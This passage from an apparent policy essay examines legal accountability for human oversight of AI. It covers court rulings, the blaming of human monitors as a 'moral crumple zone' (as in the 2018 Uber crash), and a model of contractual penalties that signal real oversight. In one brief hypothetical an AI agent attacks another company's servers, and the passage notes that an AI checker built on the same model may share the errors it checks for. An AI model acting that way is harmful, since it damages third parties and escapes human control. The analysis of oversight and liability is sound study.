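These cases are few, and they concern decisions about individuals. The invoice agent could pay a criminal €2 million without making any decision that Article 22 covers. The AI Act's oversight duties will cover more systems, but courts can't apply them yet.

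The cases also offer little guidance on stopping a frontier model. The judges looked at whether a person took part in a decision, which is closer to review than to shutdown, and never had to consider how fast or reliable a stop must be. Uber could have left a driver's account open for a day while someone checked the facts, but there would be no time for that with an agent attacking another company's servers. The judges' approach to evidence would still be useful, because a developer that says it can stop its model should have to produce records of having done so.

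### Who takes the blame

When the invoice company's hurried reviewer approves a forgery, the company can point to the name in the log and say that a trained person made the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

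Criminal law can hold the person monitoring an automated system responsible without holding the company that assigned the job responsible. After a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed someone in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the person monitoring the car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The monitor bore some of the blame, having been able to watch the road, but Uber had given one person the job of staying alert while a machine did nearly all the driving.

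The usual reply is that the law can place the duty on the deployer. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) accept that people will sometimes rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions, but hold the regulated firm responsible for countering this through training and organisation. Data protection law already works this way. The Dutch authority fined Uber, and the Amsterdam court did not ask whether the two employees in Kraków had been careless.

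This is a good answer to who pays the fine, but it doesn't stop a firm from disciplining the reviewer afterwards. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view at the time that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system. A rule could similarly protect reviewers who miss an error because their employer gave them too little time.

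A deployer can also be blamed for failures it had little control over. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how deployers will use the models, and that deployers may never learn of those weaknesses. They would keep the deployer primarily responsible and also give developers and intermediaries duties that match what each knows and controls.

### How large a penalty can be

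A provider of AI-assisted work, such as an auditor, could promise to pay a client if its oversight of the AI fails. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models how large a promise courts would enforce. The "penalty" in this model is that payment to the client, not a public fine like those in the AI Kill Switch Act. The client can't tell from a finished audit whether the provider still employs people who could catch the AI's mistakes. But a provider that has dismissed those people would be reckless to promise a large payment, so such a promise is evidence that they are still there.

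The payment has to exceed the client's loss because the client can't always prove that the work failed. If a bad audit costs €100,000 and the client can prove the failure 51% of the time, the payment must be at least €100,000 ÷ 0.51, or about €196,000, to cover the loss on average. Proof is harder when the AI that checks the work is built on the same model as the AI that produced it, because both may make the same error.

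The provider must be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. English courts reject a penalty that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Bauer makes three assumptions about what follows:

- Contracts name the largest penalty that courts might allow. Courts enforce it in full if they accept that keeping capable human overseers is a legitimate interest, and otherwise award only the actual loss.
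- Courts accept that interest only where a penalty of the size that firms expect to be enforceable would be large enough to show that a provider is capable.
- Cases differ in how easily a client can prove failure.

Let m be the penalty that firms expect courts to enforce, as a multiple of the loss, and F(m) the share of cases in which a penalty of that size is large enough. For England, Bauer sets the maximum at four times the loss, so the average that courts then enforce is

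> 1 + 3 × F(m)

Firms' expectations become self-fulfilling. If firms expect a payment of more than about 1.77 times the loss, the multiple climbs to four. If they expect less, it falls to one, which is ordinary compensation, and a promise can then show that oversight is real only if clients can prove every failure. A shortage of insurance can cause the same fall. In one of Bauer's simulations, if providers can pay only 1.5 times the loss for three periods or more, the multiple drops to one and stays there after the insurers return.

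The result no longer holds under a modest change, in which contracts name the multiple that firms expect instead of the maximum, and courts enforce that amount when they accept the interest. Bauer shows that the average is then 1 + (m − 1) × F(m), which is never higher than m. The table applies both formulas to Bauer's figures for England.

| Multiple that firms expect | Average enforced, original assumption | Average enforced, weaker assumption |
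|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.38 | 1.46 |
| 2.5 | 3.30 | 2.15 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

Under the weaker assumption, there is no tipping point. Any expectation below about 3.2 falls to 1, and any higher expectation stays where it is.

The figures also depend on uncertain assumptions about courts. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight capability as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it would remove the higher outcome in that country. The maximum of four comes from one English dispute over default interest. With a maximum of three, the tipping point rises to 2.20 and the higher outcome falls to 2.80. Firms may also be able to avoid the penalty rule by writing the payment as a price adjustment. A computer has checked part of the proof, including the argument that a collapse doesn't reverse by itself, but this doesn't show that the assumptions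 about courts are realistic.

The effect of better evidence does not depend on those assumptions. If better records raised the client's chance of proving failure from 51% to 80%, the payment needed would fall from about €196,000 to €125,000. Public fines work similarly, since a firm that expects to escape nine times in ten will discount the fine accordingly. A regulator that can't raise its fines can still make them more effective by requiring firms to keep the evidence.
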